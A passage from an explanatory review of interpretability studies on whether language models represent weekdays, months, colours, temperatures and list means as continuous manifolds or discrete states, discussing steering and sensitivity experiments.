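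The conversions from month to number and back are the least understood stages. Converting a month on a flat circle into a number requires a nonlinear step. For instance, the number's circle with period 2 separates odd months from even ones, which no weighted sum of the flat circle's two coordinates can do. The nonlinear step could use the month's angle or just treat the months as twelve separate points. Feucht and colleagues left the conversion from 14 back to February for future work.

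One way to study the first conversion is to edit the month circle, as Engels and colleagues did, and then read the total at layer 18. In a question about a six-month delay, moving the starting month from October to November should raise the total from 16 to 17. Moving it from December to January, an equally short step on the circle, should lower the total from 18 to 7. If both predictions held, the model would be using the circle to identify the month but adding on a scale that restarts each January.

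## Do points between the known values mean anything?

A fitted curve has a point for every coordinate, including the one halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The continuous manifold assumption is that each of these points stands for a value of the concept. The fit alone can't support this assumption, because it uses only the centroids. For weekdays, two experiments support it.

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model at layer 28 of 32, its answers changed smoothly as the activation moved along the curve. Little computation remains after that layer. The model rescales the final activation and takes weighted sums of its numbers to score the next token. A gradual change so close to the output therefore tends to change the scores gradually, even if the model would never produce the points in between.

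The other experiment varied the time of day. Engels and colleagues had noticed that their weekday plots had no points between adjacent days, so they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane for the day names alone. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day, and the late version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

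This is the right direction for a ring that measures time, but Engels and colleagues did not measure the size of the shift or test whether the model uses it. On an evenly spaced ring, each day spans 51.4° and each hour 2.1°. If plain "Monday" sits at noon, 6 a.m. should be about 13° behind it and the preceding midnight about 26° behind.

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested both findings and concluded that the weekdays are better described as seven separate states that lie in a circle.

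### Steering at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues steered at the weekday token in layer 2, so that most of the network could still process the change. They used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. They avoided calendar questions in the main test because these push the model towards one of seven names, which could itself produce steps. The seven day names had 74% of the next-token probability at the answer to a calendar question and 2% at the full stop of these sentences.

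Equal moves around the ring changed the output very little near each day and much more between days. Activations in later layers followed the same pattern, and the contrast grew with depth, so the unevenness doesn't arise only when the model turns its last activation into words. On the calendar questions, steering the weekday token at layer 2 again produced uneven changes, while steering the answer at layer 28 produced smooth ones.

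They also measured sensitivity, which is how much the layer 28 activation changes when the layer 2 activation moves by a tiny amount. The Jacobian J is a matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which number i at layer 28 changes with number j at layer 2. Its Frobenius norm combines the effects of all directions:

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²).

Earlier studies had found that the activations a model produces naturally can lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. Boundaries with much higher sensitivity separate the plateaus. If the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states, sensitivity should therefore dip at each day. A continuous scale would give no reason to expect these dips.

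Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and the regions of low sensitivity continued outwards beyond the ring like spokes. The table shows the ratio of sensitivity between the days to sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
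|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large only for movement along the ring. In GPT-2 XL, it is modest along the ring and absent elsewhere. The ratios for all directions are close to those for a random direction because nearly all of an activation's dimensions lie outside the ring's subspace.

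The steps could also be an artefact of the vocabulary, since the model has a separate output score for each day's name. When Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday names from the output distribution, the signal became much weaker but kept its seven peaks. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' vectors were.

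### The hour of the day

To measure the effect of time, Gupta and colleagues used prompts that gave one of 22 clock hours and then a weekday, and read the activation at the day's name in Llama 3.1 8B. The first principal component tracked the hour, and the next two contained the weekday ring. The main direction for the hour made an 88° angle with the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. The model therefore represents the time of day at this token, but almost entirely in a direction that doesn't point toward the next weekday.

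Within the plane, early hours shifted each day towards the previous one and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was only 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the days were evenly spaced around the ring, 6.3° would correspond to about three hours, whereas midnight is twelve hours from noon. Phrases that don't mention time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

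A small shift could still affect what the model predicts. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts that stop just before naming an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the model's average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 written forms of clock times. Then they moved the activation at the day's name along the ring towards the next or previous day, at every layer from 2 to 28.

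The smallest step they tried was 15% of the way to Thursday, which should add 3.6 hours if position on the ring measured time. Even moving halfway changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the direction that separates late phrases from early ones and removed its component along the ring. Steps of the same length along what remained moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore uses information about time at that token, but it doesn't use position on the ring to predict the hour.

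### Uncertainty between two days

A point between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The prompts had five levels, from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

When the prompt left the day uncertain, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. For pairs of weekdays two days apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius when the prompt clearly indicated one day to 0.43 when it was evenly split. The angle stayed about a fifth of a day from the nearest weekday, whereas an equal blend of the two weekday vectors would be a full day from each. When the prompt favoured the other day in the pair, most activations lay at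 that day's angle and moved outwards as certainty increased. This fits Olah's cone picture, in which distance from the centre measures how strongly a value is present.

Averaging over all the prompts could have hidden this pattern. If half of the activations lie at Monday's angle and half at Wednesday's, their average lies near Tuesday's, even if no activation is there. So Gupta and colleagues separated the two clusters before averaging.

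Five other ways of expressing uncertainty also gave two clusters for days two or three apart, but for neighbouring days the clusters were too close to separate cleanly. Neighbouring days matter most here because the gaps in the ring lie between them, while any wider pair has another weekday in between. The full stop may also be a poor place to look, because in web text the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the day's name.

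### Weekdays in web text

Prompts written for an experiment may miss other things that could fill the gaps between the weekdays, so Gupta and colleagues also examined their web excerpts ending in a weekday. Most of the scatter comes from shifts that all seven days share, which their correction for context removes. The correction would not remove a rotation of the ring, because a rotation moves Monday and Thursday in different directions.

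The ring's orientation hardly changed between excerpts, and the corrected activations formed seven clusters. Their remaining scatter of 0.23 ring radii is only about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring days. Ordinary contexts therefore don't seem to move a weekday's activation partway towards its neighbour's.

The search covered only excerpts that end in the name of a day, so it excluded phrases such as "the night before the election". Engels and colleagues had found that tokens for "weekend" lie between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral 7B. "Weekend" may be a separate eighth state instead of a point on a scale, but it is a natural activation in one of the gaps.

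### How far the weekday result goes

Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations a model produces naturally. Their results may also depend on the choice of curve. They used a periodic spline to match Wurgaft and colleagues, and a different path between the same centroids might avoid the sensitive regions. Their sweep varied the distance from the centre, but a better path could leave the surface it covered. They respond that if the results do depend on the curve, that would itself matter to anyone who interprets or steers along fitted splines.

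They also studied only one concept, the day of the week, and its values are discrete. Steps may be especially likely at layer 2, because the activation at a day's name has passed through only a few layers since it was one of seven fixed embeddings. A similar test on the tokens for whole numbers might give a step at every number, even if the model represents quantities continuously in later layers.

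The time-of-day results don't depend on sensitivity, so they are the strongest evidence against a continuous week. But they come from Llama, so they don't show how large the shift is in Mistral, where Engels and colleagues first saw it.

### Colour and temperature

Almost any two temperatures or colours have others between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026) includes steering experiments on both, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The 150 temperature prompts each included an outdoor temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and the colour prompts, about 900 in total, each included a hex code, which specifies a colour on a screen.

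Bhalla and colleagues divided the range of temperatures or hues into 5 to 10 equal bins and averaged the activations in each. They joined neighbouring averages with straight lines, then moved the activation of one mid-range prompt along this path in small steps. For temperature, the prompt continued with ", which is". They tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning" for temperature, and of seven names from "red" to "purple" for colour.

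The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path. But the same procedure gave smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday, so it can't distinguish a continuous concept from a discrete one. The outputs were discrete too, and a gradual shift in probability from "warm" to "hot" looks much like one from Wednesday to Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues don't report steering early layers or measuring sensitivity. In a footnote, they call their use of the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope".

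With temperatures, unlike weekdays, researchers can directly test the points between known values. They could leave out every prompt with a temperature between 60 and 70 degrees, fit a curve to the remaining activations, and check whether the activation for 65 degrees lies at the predicted point on the curve. Asking the model to convert the temperature to Celsius would also give a finer output than a choice among seven weekday names.

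### The mean of a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026), Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean and standard deviation they chose but did not state in the prompt. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Each number is a single token for this model, so the researchers could read its whole prediction at once.

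They used nine means from 300 to 700, in steps of 50, and kept the standard deviation at 100. The activations at the commas formed a smooth curve ordered by mean. A second curve appeared when they held the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation. Other models in the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves.

The true mean can take any value, and the model has to estimate it from the numbers it receives. The average of 100 numbers from such a list typically differs from the true mean by about 10, so the model's estimates should vary even between lists with the same true mean. Activations between the nine centroids should therefore occur naturally. The published analysis groups activations by true mean, so it doesn't test whether the differences between lists in the same group move activations along the curve.

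Sarfati and colleagues then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 500. When they moved along the straight line from the 300 centroid to the 700 centroid, the predicted mean reached 500, but the predicted spread became much too large. When they moved along a spline through the centroids, the mean rose while the spread stayed close to 100. Steering along directions built from linear probes for the nine means kept the spread steady only between about 300 and 500.

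The spline result is weak evidence about the points between centroids, partly because 500 is itself one of the centroids. Steering at the last layer also makes success likely. Apart from the final rescaling, moving halfway between two activations averages their output scores, which are the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. For a bell curve centred on m with standard deviation σ, the logarithm is

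−(x − m)²/(2σ²) + constant.

Averaging this expression for m = 300 and m = 350 gives the same expression with m = 325, so the result is another bell curve with the same spread. The output would suggest that the model represents a mean of 325, even if the model never produced the averaged activation itself. Real outputs depart from this calculation over long distances, as the straight-line result shows, but neighbouring centroids are only 50 apart, so the calculation may still be close between them. Steering in an earlier layer, or fitting the curve only to the means 300, 500 and 700, would be a harder test.

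Sarfati and colleagues also observed how the model changes its estimate without steering. When the mean of a list switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean soon followed, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model did not move along the curve of constant spread, so the points between 300 and 700 on that curve are not simply stages it passes through when its estimate changes.

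Mean and spread are not fully separate coordinates either. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for other combinations of the two by adding a displacement along the mean curve to one along the spread curve. The predicted centroids did not match the real ones. The researchers say their results are limited to numerical settings.

### Which concepts have a continuous coordinate

We don't know whether any of these continuous quantities would pass the tests that weekdays fail, because the published experiments did not apply those tests to them. The table lists the evidence for each test.

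| Concept | Natural activations between fitted values | Smooth change under steering | Steering in an early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Not from time of day; unclear for uncertainty | Yes, layers 19 and 28 | Steps |
| Colour and temperature | Available but not compared with the path | Yes, layer 19 | Not reported |
| Mean of a number list | Expected but not measured | Yes, last layer | Not reported |
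| Car position, video model | Recorded along the curve | Yes, encoder output | Not reported |

The best evidence for a continuous coordinate comes from the car's position in the video model of Wurgaft and colleagues. The position varies continuously, the model receives pictures from along the whole road, and steering along the curve produces coherent pictures of the car at intermediate places. In a language model, the strongest candidate is the mean of a number list, because its values don't have their own words. A continuous coordinate is plausible for colour and temperature, but their steering results are no stronger than those for weekdays.

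Some ordered concepts have no intermediate values. A character count can't be 42.5, so the point for 42.5 on Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve doesn't have to mean anything, and Gupta and colleagues' objection would not undermine the shift the model applies to the whole curve. Years are different, because text often mentions parts of them. A researcher could check whether "early 1969" and "late 1969" lie on either side of the 1969 centroid, whether their distance from it is the right fraction of the distance between neighboring years, and whether moving the activation by that amount changes the month the model predicts.
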